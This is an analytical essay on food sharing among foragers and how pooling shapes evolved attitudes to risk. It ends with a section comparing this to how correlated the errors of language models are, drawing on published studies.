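Foragers could not easily apply the Hopi rule to a whole year's food. A farmer knows after the harvest roughly how much corn the family has, and the corn keeps. A Hadza hunter with 75 kg of meat doesn't know whether his family will be short next month, and could not save the meat even if he did. His family needs only a small part of the carcass that day, so he would give most of it away under either restricted sharing or full pooling.

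Meeting one's own needs first does apply to smaller foods. Townsend, Aktipis and Cronk (Anthropology News, 2021), citing Berbesque and colleagues, describe a Hadza pattern of "eat first, share later." Hadza who can forage eat as they go, then bring any surplus back for those who were unlucky or unable to go out. This protects foragers from having to share a very small harvest with the whole camp. The Maasai rule that a partner should give only what he can spare similarly protects his herd.

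### Clusters around hunters

Sharing within smaller groups might also limit the damage from a bad year. Plana, Pérez and Abeliuk (2023), in *Modularity of food-sharing networks minimises the risk for individual and group starvation*, searched for the best sharing networks among 12 simulated people, some of them hunters. At each time step, every hunter has the same chance of killing an animal that provides a fixed number of portions. The hunter eats one portion and passes the rest to a randomly chosen contact, who does the same, and so on until the food runs out. Nobody can store food or combine portions from different kills. A person dies after ten steps in a row without eating, and a full life lasts 1,000 steps.

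Plana and colleagues searched with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly alters a set of networks and keeps the better ones. One goal was equal access, meaning that people's chances of eating at each step should be as similar as possible. The other was low individual starvation risk. To measure this risk, they calculated each person's expected number of runs of ten or more steps without food, added the standard deviation of that number, and averaged the scores across the network.

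When equal access was the only goal, the best networks were dense, with the hunters feeding one large group. When low starvation risk was the only goal and hunters succeeded on 8% of steps or fewer, the hunters gave nothing to anyone else. At 15% they shared mainly with one another.

Plana and colleagues then looked for networks in which neither goal could be improved without making the other worse. When hunters succeeded on at most 15% of steps, some of these networks had close-knit clusters around different hunters, but this was not typical. On a measure of local clustering, where 1 means that all of a person's contacts share with each other, the clearest example scored 0.45 and the median was 0.06. When food was more reliable, the two goals favoured much the same dense networks.

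Plana and colleagues note that the clusters resemble the groups of households that Dyble and colleagues found among the Agta and Mbendjele, and suggest that such groups may have been a good way to distribute scarce food. But this result depends on a starvation measure that, strangely, keeps counting runs without food after the first, although the first would have been fatal. Someone who eats occasionally therefore has many more runs than someone who never eats, whose single run lasts a lifetime.

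In Plana and colleagues' formula, where lower scores are better, a person who never eats scores about 0.011, and someone who eats on half of all steps scores 0.013. Someone who eats on 9% of steps has the worst score. When food is scarce, the measure therefore improves if some people get nothing. In one of their own examples, extra links raise most non-hunters' chance of eating from 2% to 3.5% per step, but the network's score worsens from 0.261 to 0.315.

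The clusters also appear in conditions that hardly anyone could survive. Hunters succeed on 15% of steps and together produce no more than 12 portions even if they all succeed at once, so the average person eats on at most 15% of steps. At that rate, 1,000 steps would contain about 29 runs without food long enough to be fatal. A person would need to eat on about 48% of steps to have an even chance of surviving all 1,000. The model therefore gives little reason to believe that clusters in real camps arose because they prevent starvation.

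The model also can't show whether restricted sharing is better than full pooling, because everyone in it eats first and passes on the rest. A simulation by Pereda and colleagues (2017), which Plana and colleagues discuss, comes closer to answering this because its sharing strategies evolve. When survival was moderately difficult, individuals in the simulated populations came to give away only what they didn't need to survive, and fewer of them starved. When survival was easy, strategies drifted at random. When it was very difficult, the population kept switching between strategies.

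### Do people stop sharing in a famine?

If equal division would leave everyone with too little, a household that has just enough is better off keeping its food. Kohler and Van West (1996) looked for signs of this in archaeological evidence from AD 901 to 1300 in the Mesa Verde region of the south-western United States. They expected Pueblo farmers there to live together and exchange food when harvests were adequate, and to stop exchanging it when harvests were very poor.

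According to Winterhalder and colleagues, cooperating was most valuable when the Chacoan system, a large network of communities, was forming. The system's end and the later abandonment of the region coincided with conditions that favoured withdrawal. The researchers regard this as strong support for the prediction. But long droughts could have driven people away whether or not they had stopped sharing, and a few coincidences over four centuries are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

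Colson (1979), cited by Winterhalder and colleagues, provides more direct evidence that people hide food in bad years. She reported that the Gwembe Tonga, farmers in southern Africa, might process their grain indoors after a poor harvest so that neighbours could not see how much they had. She also told of a starving boy among the Makah, on the Pacific coast of North America, who worked out how to prepare crabs silently so that he would not have to share them.

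The best-known account of sharing breaking down completely is *The Mountain People* (1972), Colin Turnbull's book about the Ik, who forage and grow crops in the mountains of northern Uganda. Turnbull described people deserting children, mistreating the old and weak, and snatching food from their own family members. He thought that chronic scarcity had given the Ik a culture of selfishness, and he recommended that soldiers round them up, break up their families and move them away so that the culture would die out.

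Townsend lived among the Ik throughout 2016 and for parts of the next two years, and found them friendly and generous. A hungry person who comes across a neighbour eating can take some of the food without asking. Many Ik believe that earth spirits called *kijawika* reward generous people and punish selfish ones. In games where they could give money to an anonymous stranger, the Ik gave about as much on average as people in other societies. They gave far more when the researchers said that the recipient was needy and reminded them of the spirits. The researchers made both changes together, so the games don't show how much each contributed.

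These findings are strong evidence against a lasting culture of selfishness, but they do not show that Turnbull was wrong about what people did in the 1960s. He arrived during an unusually severe drought and famine, after the Ik had lost some of their best hunting grounds to a national park. Townsend and her co-authors think he mistook the effects of starvation for a way of life.

Hunger can change people's behaviour whatever their culture. In an experiment at the University of Minnesota during the Second World War, 36 conscientious objectors lived on a semi-starvation diet for six months and lost over a quarter of their body weight. They became irritable, quarrelsome, withdrawn and obsessed with food. The experiment shows that some of what Turnbull saw could have come from hunger alone, although the men were volunteers who knew that it would end, and they didn't have to choose between feeding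 themselves and feeding their children.

Sharing may also change as a famine goes on. Dirks surveyed historical and ethnographic accounts of food shortages and found that sharing may increase in an early phase of alarm. If the shortage is severe and lasts, people become weaker, reduce their social activities and use their remaining energy to look for food. The Ik told researchers that they, too, share more when times are particularly hard. If households respond to the threshold, we would expect them to share more at first and less later, since early in a famine there may still be enough for everybody.

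Exhaustion would produce the same pattern, but different people should then stop sharing first. If households are protecting the minimum they need to survive, those with barely enough should stop giving while those with a clear surplus continue. If exhaustion is the cause, the hungriest should stop first, and they would have had little to give anyway. Turnbull's account, as Anthropology News presents it, does not include the household food records needed to tell which explanation is right.

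Neither rule could have fed everyone when famine left the whole area short, unless food came from outside. The Ik accept that many people will die in the worst famines and that they can do little about it. But their sharing customs survived the famine of the 1960s, and the Maasai resumed their osotua partnerships after the Emutai, once conditions improved.

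## How pooling changes the risk attitudes that selection favours

When a camp has enough food overall, a hunter who can eat from his neighbours' catch will still eat on days he comes home with nothing. This may make riskier ways of getting food worthwhile for him. His attitude to variation in what he eats follows from the fitness function, which sharing doesn't alter. His attitude to variation in what he brings home should also depend on how much of that variation reaches his own meals.

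### A safe food and a risky one

In the earlier example, a hunter brings home 9 units of food or 1 with equal chance, and expected offspring equal the square root of the food eaten. Suppose each forager can instead dig roots, which always yield 4.5 units. Hunting brings in half a unit more on average, but a forager who eats alone has more expected offspring if he digs roots (2.121) than if he hunts (2.000).

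If two hunters with independent luck pool everything, their average fitness is 2.118, still slightly lower than if they dug roots. With three hunters it is 2.162, so hunting becomes the better choice. Pooling changes the best way of getting food, but fitness is still the square root of the food eaten, and all of these people would still rather eat a steady 5 units than gamble between 9 and 1.

| Foragers who pool everything | Expected offspring if all hunt | Steady ration worth the same | Gain to each member if one hunts and the rest dig |
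|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | 4.00 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 2.118 | 4.49 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 2.162 | 4.67 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 2.183 | 4.77 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 2.212 | 4.89 | 0.05 |

The last column is in units of food and starts from a camp where everyone digs. It shows that two people who pool do best if one hunts and the other digs, which gives them 2.128 expected offspring each. The third column gives the steady ration above which the whole group should switch to a safe food. A lone forager should give up hunting for any ration above 4 units, but a group of eight hunters should do so only for more than 4.89.

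### The general rule

When a forager's catch changes by one unit, his own food changes by *k* units. If he puts a fraction *t* of his catch into a pool that *n* people divide equally, *k* is 1 − *t* + *t*/*n*. Someone who pools everything with seven others has a *k* of one eighth. An Ache family on a forest trek gave away 80% of its food, so its *k* was about 0.2.

Now suppose he is considering a small gamble that raises his average catch by *m* and adds variance *v*, independently of everything else he eats. His average food rises by *km*. The variance of his food rises by *k*²*v*, because variance is an average of squared distances. If *u* is the fitness function, with slope *u*′ and curvature *u*″, his expected offspring change by approximately

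*u*′*km* + ½*u*″*k*²*v*.

Dividing by *u*′*k*, and writing *A* for absolute risk aversion (−*u*″/*u*′), we find that the gamble is worth taking when

*m* > ½*kAv*.

A forager who keeps his whole catch needs *m* to exceed ½*Av*. One who eats only a fraction *k* of his catch should therefore act as if his risk aversion were *k* times as strong. Under equal division, a Hadza household of five in a camp of 55 would eat about an eleventh of its own kill, so it should treat small hunting risks as if it were an eleventh as risk-averse.

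We can check the rule against the example. Near 5 units of food, the square-root function has a risk aversion of 0.1, and the variance of the hunter's catch is 16. By the rule, a lone forager needs an extra 0.8 units on average to make up for the risk (the exact figure is 1). Someone in a pool of three needs only 0.27, and someone in a pool of two needs 0.4. Both figures are below the 0.5 that hunting adds, so the rule favours hunting in both pools. That is right for the pool of three but wrong for the pool of two, because the rule is accurate only for small gambles, and a gamble between 9 units and 1 is not small.

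The rule also applies on the convex part of an S-shaped fitness function, where a starving person gains from gambling. Risk aversion is negative there, and a small *k* brings it closer to zero. A starving person who expects neighbours to feed him has less reason to gamble on a large but unlikely return. Sharing should therefore make well-fed people more willing to take production risks and starving people less willing.

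### Why common shocks are different

So far, the gamble has been independent of the rest of the forager's food. But part of that food comes from other people's catches, and their luck may resemble his. Let *C* be the covariance between his gamble and the rest of his food, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together. The variance of what he eats then rises by *k*²*v* + 2*kC*, and the condition becomes

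*m* > *A*(½*kv* + *C*).

The share *k* reduces the weight of his own independent luck, but *C* counts in full.

Suppose eight people pool everything and seven of them already hunt. If the hunters' catches are independent, then with the numbers above the eighth should join them when hunting adds at least 0.1 units on average. This threshold rises to 0.45 if the correlation between their catches is 0.25, and to 1.5 if they always succeed or fail together. The last figure is almost twice the threshold for a lone forager, because the eighth hunter would be adding to a risk that already affects everything he eats.

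A large camp that pools everything can also divide its members between hunting and digging. We can work out the best division exactly:

- If hunters' luck is independent, everyone should hunt.
- If all the hunters in a camp share the same luck but camps are independent of each other, two people in seven should hunt.
- If the whole population shares the same luck, one person in seven should hunt.

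The last drop, from two in seven to one in seven, comes from the extra penalty on aggregate risk in Robson's criterion. In both cases of shared luck, a lone forager who split his time between hunting and digging in the same proportions as the camp would eat just as well. Pooling lets a camp divide the work between people but doesn't protect them any further against the common shock.

A population might reach a split like one in seven if its members differ in boldness, as Heller and Nehama suggest for people and Bergstrom for squirrels. The population still needs this variety when people share food within camps.

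Exchanging food between regions can make hunting a better choice than digging roots. Suppose that all the hunters in a region share the same luck, but luck is independent between regions, and the regions exchange food until everyone has the same amount. If everybody hunts, the long-run growth factor is 2.119 with four regions, just below the 2.121 from digging roots, and 2.147 with five. People with enough partners in other regions can therefore take up a risky food that would be a mistake if they depended only on their own region.

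### Wilson's syndicates

The economist Robert Wilson studied the same problem in *The Theory of Syndicates* (1968). He used "syndicate" to mean a group that makes a joint decision under uncertainty and divides the result among its members. He showed that if a syndicate divides its risks efficiently, its risk tolerance (one divided by absolute risk aversion) equals the sum of its members' risk tolerances.

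If eight identical foragers each have a risk aversion of 0.1, each has a risk tolerance of 10 and the group has a tolerance of 80. The group's risk aversion is then 0.0125, an eighth of each member's. The *k* rule gives the same reduction for eight people who pool everything.

Wilson's theory also covers unequal members, each of whom should bear a share of any small risk in proportion to his risk tolerance. With the square-root fitness function, this tolerance is twice the amount of food a person eats, so if one of two partners eats three times as much as the other, he should bear three quarters of a risk they share. Dividing gains and losses equally is efficient among people who are equally well fed, but otherwise it puts too much of the risk on the hungrier ones.

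A group can use these results to decide which risks to take and how to divide them, but the results don't cover whether each member will do the work. Getting everyone to work is a serious problem in a camp that pools its food.

### What else a small share does

When sharing means that a forager bears only an eighth of any shortfall in his catch, he also keeps only an eighth of the extra food he gets by working harder. Robson and Robalino remark that it is not at all obvious to an economist how selfish individuals could sustain sharing across a whole band.

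Suppose hunting is more tiring than digging, and the extra effort harms the hunter as much as losing 0.1 units of food. If all eight people in the group hunt, each is still about 0.29 units better off than if all dig. But when one of them changes from digging to hunting, his own diet improves by only about 0.05 units, whether or not the others hunt. This is less than the 0.1 units he loses through effort, so he does better to dig and share any meat the others bring back. If the willingness to hunt were inherited, diggers would have more offspring than hunters in the same camp, even though camps of hunters would grow faster than camps of diggers.

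Letting the hunter keep more does not solve the problem in this example. Starting from a camp of diggers, a hunter gains at most 0.07 units, when *k* is two sevenths. If he keeps more than that, he bears too much risk, and if he keeps less, he gets too little of the extra food.

Sharing with relatives can make up some of the difference, because food eaten by a hunter's kin also helps to spread his genes. If his average relatedness to his seven campmates is 0.1, about 21% of any rise in the average catch counts towards his genetic success, rather than the 12.5% that would count if they were unrelated. If campmates all share the same inherited disposition to hunt, the food he gives away supports that disposition as much as the food he eats, so selection can favour the choice that is best for the whole group.

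Danger is another obstacle, because a hunter who shares his meat gets *k* of the extra food but bears all of the extra risk of death. Sharing should therefore make people more willing to risk coming home empty-handed, but not more willing to risk a snakebite or confront a leopard. If a food is dangerous to get, wide sharing may even make people less willing to pursue it.

Display can favour taking more risk. If a large kill wins a man a wife or allies, he benefits even if others eat nearly all of the meat. He might then accept a risk that lowers his average catch, which insurance alone would never justify for someone with a concave fitness function.

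### Inherited boldness or a flexible response?

Even if sharing makes hunting the better choice, selection may favour people who take more risks when sharing insures them against failure, rather than people who are innately bold.

Suppose that in half of all generations people live in groups of eight that pool everything, and in the other half they eat alone. A type that always digs roots multiplies by 2.121 each generation. A type that always hunts multiplies by 2.212 in sharing generations and 2.000 in the others, which gives a long-run factor of 2.103. A type that hunts in sharing generations and digs roots in the others has a long-run factor of 2.166, so it outgrows both.

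Robson and Robalino show that this holds generally when different gambles suit different environments and people can tell which environment they are in. They compare this flexibility with that of North American red squirrels. When a warming climate made spruce cones more abundant, females had their first young 18 days earlier on average.

Foragers are well placed to respond in this way because they can easily see whether their neighbours share. The same person may also need to change his behaviour within a few months. The Ache, for example, shared food with a much larger proportion of the families around them on forest treks than at their settlement, so a fixed attitude to risk that suited the treks might not suit the settlement.

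General boldness would also be a poor substitute for a flexible response because sharing makes only some risks safer. Someone who inherited a liking for all risks would take more chances with droughts and leopards too. A fixed attitude could still evolve if people kept the same sharing rules for many generations, or if they could not tell beforehand whether others would feed them, but it would have to be specific to the kinds of risk that sharing covers.

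People adjust their risk-taking to their circumstances. In *Dying to cooperate* (2021), Ibbotson, Jimenez-Romero and Page studied the stag hunt, a game in which two people can catch a stag only if both pursue it, while either can catch a hare alone. Hunting stag is risky because the partner may go after hares. In their simulations, each individual inherited a fixed preference for one kind of prey. Human participants then played an online version in which they chose for themselves, and they favoured the stag when conditions were harsher and starvation was close.

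The experiment does not test the *k* rule, because the players were responding to need rather than to insurance, and the risk came from their partner's choice rather than from luck in finding food. But it shows that people can change their attitude to a risk within a single game, which makes it harder to infer an inherited attitude from someone's behaviour in one setting.

### What evolves in simulated groups

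Selection can favour caution in a small group even if the fitness function is a straight line and everyone's luck is independent. The biologist John Gillespie showed in the 1970s that when a population stays at a fixed size *N*, variance in offspring numbers reduces a type's effective fitness by about that variance divided by *N*. A larger family adds to the total number of offspring competing for the available places, so doubling a family's size less than doubles its share of the next generation.

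A gamble between no offspring and two has a variance of 1. In a group of 100, that gamble is about as good as a certain 0.99 offspring, and in a population of 10,000 it is almost as good as a certain 1. Similarly, in simulations, caution evolves in groups of around 100 whose members each make one large gamble in their lives, but little or no caution evolves in populations of several thousand. The preference for caution also weakens if individuals gamble many times. Dividing a large population into small groups preserves this preference, even with a lot of migration, as long as people compete for places only within their own group.

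These models contain no food sharing, but we can work out roughly what sharing would do. If a gambler pools all his food with the people he competes against, he eats the same as they do, so his luck can't put him ahead of them or behind them. That removes this reason for caution, along with any advantage over them from a higher average catch. If he pools half, his average lead over them is half as large and its variance is a quarter as large. Selection on attitudes to production risk may therefore be weak in either direction when people compete mainly with those they share with.

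The result for small groups also depends on how the model handles reproduction. Kolodny and Stern (2017), in *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics*, simulated competition between two strategies that differed in risk. How the population reproduced from one generation to the next, its size and the number of decisions in a lifetime all significantly affected which strategy selection favoured, sometimes in unexpected ways. Living in small groups is therefore not enough to predict how cautious people will become.

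#### Selfish risk-takers

*Selfish risk-seeking can provide an evolutionary advantage* (Testori, Eisenbarth and Hoyle, 2022) comes closer to the question by including a common pot of food. Its simulated communities start with 250 individuals of two types. Generous, risk-averse individuals harvest 50% of the resources available to them and put everything into the pot. Selfish risk-seekers harvest 80% and contribute a fifth of their harvest, but may die while harvesting. The contents of the pot grow by half, and everyone gets an equal share.

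Risk-seekers came to make up about 85% of the community when they faced a 25% chance of death. With no danger, they multiplied so fast that the population outgrew its resources and died out. Testori and colleagues also tried a version in which generous individuals matched the previous generation's average contribution. In that version, risk-seekers were still the majority at a 25% chance of death, but generous individuals outnumbered them at 50%.

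The two types differ in generosity as well as in risk-taking, so this result does not show that sharing favours risk-takers. The model does not include a generous risk-seeker, who would pool his whole extra harvest and get back the same share as everyone else. In a community of 250, he would take a one-in-four chance of dying and gain almost nothing. The selfish risk-seeker does well because he keeps 80% of his harvest, which makes his *k* high.

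The model therefore illustrates the problem of incentives better than the benefit of insurance. Testori and colleagues believe that individuals succeed by combining selfishness with risk-seeking, and suggest letting the two traits evolve separately. An important comparison would be a cautious but selfish individual, who would keep 40% of the available resources without risking his life, while a selfish risk-seeker who survived would keep 64%.

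#### Caution that leads to giving

In another model, attitudes to risk and generosity evolve together, but for a different reason. Evans (2018), in *Pay-off scarcity causes evolution of risk-aversion and extreme altruism*, placed simulated individuals on a grid where they played the ultimatum game, in which one player offers the other a share of a resource. If the other accepts, they divide it as proposed; otherwise both get nothing.

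Evans made games so rare that most individuals died without playing one. Anyone who received even a small payoff was then almost certain to be the richest in the neighbourhood. Selection favoured strategies that reduced the chance of getting nothing, even at the expense of a lower average payoff. Generous offers were less likely to be refused, and in one case, with about one game every 80 lifetimes, individuals evolved to offer 70% on average.

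Here caution leads to giving, whereas under the *k* rule sharing leads to boldness. Evans's individuals give to complete an immediate bargain and expect no help later, so they are not insuring themselves. If human generosity had evolved this way, societies that shared a lot might also be very cautious, so comparing societies could hide the effect of insurance.

#### Unequal groups

The closest model to food sharing among foragers is about animals. In *Risk-sensitive foraging and the evolution of cooperative breeding and reproductive skew*, Poethke and Liebig (2008) consider individuals that forage separately and then share resources for reproduction. They vary the foragers' average success, how much success differs between individuals, and the resources needed to raise young. Changes in these factors that make sharing more beneficial in egalitarian groups make it less beneficial in groups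 where a few members do most of the breeding.

A common pool evens out the food individuals have for breeding only if they all draw on it. If one dominant pair uses most of the food to breed, the others may face greater differences in reproductive success than if they had foraged alone. The Ache and Hadza are closer to the egalitarian case. But Poethke and Liebig ask when variable foraging makes sharing worthwhile, not how sharing changes inherited attitudes to risk.

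### Evidence from small-scale societies

Foragers should be more willing to pursue a food with an irregular supply, such as big game, when they share it widely, provided that it brings in more on average and that they don't all fail at once. Herman Pontzer, an anthropologist who has compared the energy budgets of the Hadza and the Tsimane with those of great apes, believes that sharing provides a safety net that lets some people take such risks. According to PBS NC's *We Evolved to Seek High-Risk, High-Reward Foods*, he and his colleagues found that both groups spent a lot of energy getting food but brought home many calories quickly.

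This fits the idea of a safety net but does not test it, because a comparison of energy budgets can't show whether people would hunt less if their neighbours stopped feeding them. They may also have begun sharing because they were already hunting large animals, which provide more meat than one family can use.

#### Hadza games and children's foraging

Apicella, Crittenden and Tobolsky (2016), in *Hunter-gatherer Males are More Risk-seeking than Females, Even in Late Childhood*, measured attitudes to risk among the Hadza with two games. In 2010, 233 people chose between a guaranteed amount of maize and a gamble that could win them more. In 2013, 102 people decided how much honey to stake on a gamble. Males took more risk than females in both games, though the differences were small to medium. The gap widened through childhood and was largest among adolescents, but the samples of children were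 small.

Apicella and colleagues also examined the food that 357 children brought back to camp. As boys got older, their returns became more variable but stayed about the same on average. Girls' returns did not become more variable with age. They conclude that boys begin to pursue riskier foods in late childhood, in line with the division of labour between men and women.

Sharing could contribute to this difference even though boys and girls live in the same camps. If people share meat more widely than plants, a boy learning to hunt has a smaller *k* for his catch than a girl has for the roots she digs. But insurance makes a person willing to accept risk only in return for a higher average, and the boys' average did not rise. They may have been developing skills that would benefit them later. They may also have been showing off, although Apicella and colleagues found only weak evidence that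 men take more risks when they have more mating opportunities.

#### Cautious children in foraging communities

Two sets of experiments found that children from societies with a foraging tradition were unusually cautious, the opposite of what we might expect if sharing gave people a general liking for risk. *The developmental origins of risk and time preferences* (Amir et al., 2019) compared children in the United States, India and Argentina with Shuar children in Amazonian Ecuador, whose families forage and grow crops. The Shuar children were more risk-averse than the others. Among the Shuar, those in areas with stronger links to markets took more risks.

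*Children's risk preferences vary across sexes, social contexts, and cultures* (Stengelin, Maurits and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 144 children aged 6 to 10 in rural Namibia. Half were Hai||om, who traditionally hunt and gather, and half were Ovambo, who traditionally farm and herd. In each round, a child chose between a transparent ball with one sweet and an opaque ball that was equally likely to hold two sweets or none. Both groups were risk-averse, and the Hai||om children were more risk-averse than the Ovambo children.

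The children made some choices alone, some while another child watched, and some after working with another child to move the balls down a ramp. Boys took more risks than girls, especially in front of others. Working together made no further difference, but this is not good evidence against insurance, because each child chose separately and the researchers did not pool the sweets.

Such games are weak evidence about production risk for a more basic reason. If a child eats the prize himself, his *k* for that prize is 1, however much his family shares at home, so he should be as cautious as his fitness function implies. The Namibian gamble also had the same average as the safe option. Under the *k* rule, no amount of sharing would make a risk-averse person prefer it, and complete insurance would only make him indifferent. The Hai||om could therefore be cautious in the game and still be bold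 in choosing which foods to pursue.

The comparisons between societies have other possible explanations too. Families with access to markets may be richer, and a child who often has sweets loses less by gambling with one. The Hai||om also no longer live mainly by foraging. They combine gathering with crops and government pensions, and the law forbids them to hunt big game.

#### Learning and inheritance

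Some differences in risk attitudes depend on upbringing. Stengelin and colleagues cite a study by Liu and Zuo of the Mosuo, a matrilineal people in China, and their Han neighbours. At around age nine, Han girls were more risk-averse than Han boys, but Mosuo girls were less risk-averse than Mosuo boys. The Mosuo pattern reversed later, when children from the two communities went to school together. Natural selection on inherited attitudes can't cause a change within one childhood, although people may inherit the ability to adjust.

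The best evidence that insurance makes people take more production risk comes from farmers in northern Ghana. Dean Karlan and colleagues offered rainfall insurance to randomly selected farmers there (*Agricultural Decisions after Relaxing Credit and Risk Constraints*, 2014). Insured farmers invested more in their crops and made riskier production choices. The insurance paid out when rain failed across an area, a shock that neighbours cannot cover for each other. The result supports the prediction that people take more of a risk when someone not exposed to it will share the loss. But the farmers changed their behaviour soon after they got the insurance, so they were responding flexibly.

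Comparisons between species would be more relevant to inherited attitudes. *Sex and Age Differences in Decision-Making Under Risk*, a study of wild macaques in Bali, summarises earlier research in which primates that rely on variable foods, such as chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys, tended to take risks. Species with more stable diets or harsher environments, such as gorillas and lemurs, tended to avoid them. However, later experiments found that chimpanzees, capuchins and rhesus macaques could be bold or cautious depending on the task. The comparison is also based on what the animals eat rather than how much they share.

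None of these studies shows that food sharing has changed people's inherited attitudes to risk. The argument that it should have comes from models, which also suggest that a flexible response would usually do better. A first step would be to let the same foragers choose between safe and risky foods, both when they keep what they get and when they pool it with campmates. If they took more risk under pooling when their luck was independent, but not when one draw decided everyone's catch, they would be following the *k* rule. Finding out whether they inherited that response or learned it by growing up among people who share would require different evidence, such as comparisons between close relatives who grew up under different sharing customs.

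## Would a diverse population of AI systems pool risk?

A company that uses several AI systems may hope that they won't all fail at once, just as a hunter hopes that someone in camp has meat when he comes home with nothing. AI systems could pool risk as foragers do only under three conditions:

- The systems' failures are not strongly correlated.
- Some rule moves resources or finished work from systems that succeed to those that fail.
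- Selection acts on a lineage whose members are spread across the pool, so that they don't all fail together.

Diversity among AI systems helps only by making their outcomes less correlated. Diverse systems that never help one another are like people who live in many regions but never send each other food. They could still have a spreading gain if they belong to one lineage, but a smoothing gain requires transfers.

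The comparison with foragers is an analogy, not a finding from research on AI. Tieman and Markou's *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) draws a related analogy from ecology, where a system withstands shocks better if the parts that do the same job respond to them differently. Hedden and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a quick comparison with planting a single crop should not convince us that using one algorithm for every decision is bad. The forager analogy likewise needs separate evidence for each condition.

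### Giving the same wrong answer

Most of the evidence on correlation concerns large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions and 71 models on a second set of about 14,000. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first set and 60% in the second. If they had chosen among the wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 13% and 33% of the time.

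These percentages can't go into the variance formula because they don't measure how often two models fail on the same question. Two models could fail on exactly the same questions without ever giving the same wrong answer, or fail independently and still give the same wrong answer whenever both failed.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, took the agreement they observed between models and subtracted the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each band. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. But this measure doesn't fit pooling either, because it counts two different wrong answers as disagreement, and two models that both fail have nothing to share, whichever wrong answers they give.

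Similar writing is even weaker evidence. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. Two models' answers were on average 71–82% similar in meaning. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that answers to the same request look similar on this measure even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, the original study's threshold for convergence. The original study's pairs passed that threshold two or three times as often, so this doesn't explain all of the similarity. Neither study compared the models with people answering the same requests.

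Models with similar writing don't necessarily make the same mistakes. Tieman and Markou compared all 703 pairs among 38 models on ten sets of test questions. Pairs whose writing differed most in meaning gave the same wrong answers about as often as pairs whose writing differed least. A different measure, based on how much space a compression program can save by using patterns common to two models' text, did predict shared mistakes. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, agreement on wrong answers averaged 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the least similar.

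### How strongly failures are correlated

The variance formula depends on the correlation between what two producers bring home. For two AI models, we can use the correlation between their results over a set of questions, counting a right answer as one unit of food and a wrong answer as none. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured this correlation for up to 67 models, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured it for models that judge which of two answers is better.

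When models give numerical answers, the correlation between their errors serves the same purpose. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports it for rough estimates of quantities, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) for forecasts. Kim and colleagues also calculated it for ratings of job applicants.

| Task | Models compared | Typical correlation between two models' errors |
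|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (Chen) | 67 | 0.53 |
| Multiple-choice science questions (Chen) | 52 | 0.25 |
| Judging answers, leading models (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 |
| Judging answers, small freely available models (Hossain and colleagues) | 5, each with two sets of instructions | 0.21 |
| Rough estimates (*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*) | 15 | 0.59 |
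| Forecasts (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 3 | 0.77 |
| Rating job applicants (Kim and colleagues) | 20 | About 0.65 |

The last two figures may be too high. An unexpected event makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction, even if they reasoned independently. Kim and colleagues measured errors against human ratings, so a human misjudgement would look like an error that all the models shared.

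The correlation also depends on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports a correlation of 0.74 between Claude and Gemini over 568 forecasting questions. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini over 62 questions of a different kind, although every pair in a group of other models had a correlation above 0.85.

Using models from different companies does little to reduce the correlation. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, and 0.40 among three versions of Google's Gemini. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company had more in common, as did Chen, but the differences were modest. Whether models come from different companies is therefore only a rough guide to their independence, as distance is for forager camps.

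How similarly two models behave seems to depend more on their capability than on whether they share a provider. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026), seven models made trading decisions in 64 scenarios. The more capable two models were, the more alike they traded after allowing for their response to mispricing, while sharing a provider made no significant difference.

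Mixing strong and weak models reduces the correlation between their errors but can also lower the average quality. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small ones. Six leading models used as judges provided as much information as 1.9 judges with unrelated errors, and adding five small ones raised this to 3.8. Yet the majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for three leading models from different companies.

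### What pooling could achieve

Chen's figure of 0.53 is the kind of correlation the variance formula uses. If 67 equally reliable models pooled their results completely, 54% of a single model's variance would remain. With eight models, 59% would remain, so going from eight models to 67 removes only about five percentage points more. If the models' failures were independent, pooling across all 67 would leave only 1.5%.

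Ross and colleagues use the same formula and find a similar limit in their trading experiment. The part of a model's decision that mispricing did not explain had a variance of 0.021. Averaging over any number of such models could not reduce that variance below 0.010.

Correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose two models each fail on half of all questions, independently of each other. If a third fails exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong, all three fail together on a quarter of the questions. If it fails exactly when only one of the first two does, all three never fail together, even though every pair is uncorrelated in both cases.

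In Chen's mathematics test, all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 problems, or about 5%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise results predicted that all of them would fail on about 2%. Seventeen problems is a small number, but no sharing rule could have helped with them, because no model had a correct answer to share.

However, these correlations are for models answering the same question. In practice, AI systems often do different jobs at the same time, and one model's mistake in a calculation is weak evidence about whether another will mistranslate a letter. Tests may therefore greatly overstate how often AI systems in use fail on the same day. They are more useful for judging whether one system could take over a job at which another has failed.

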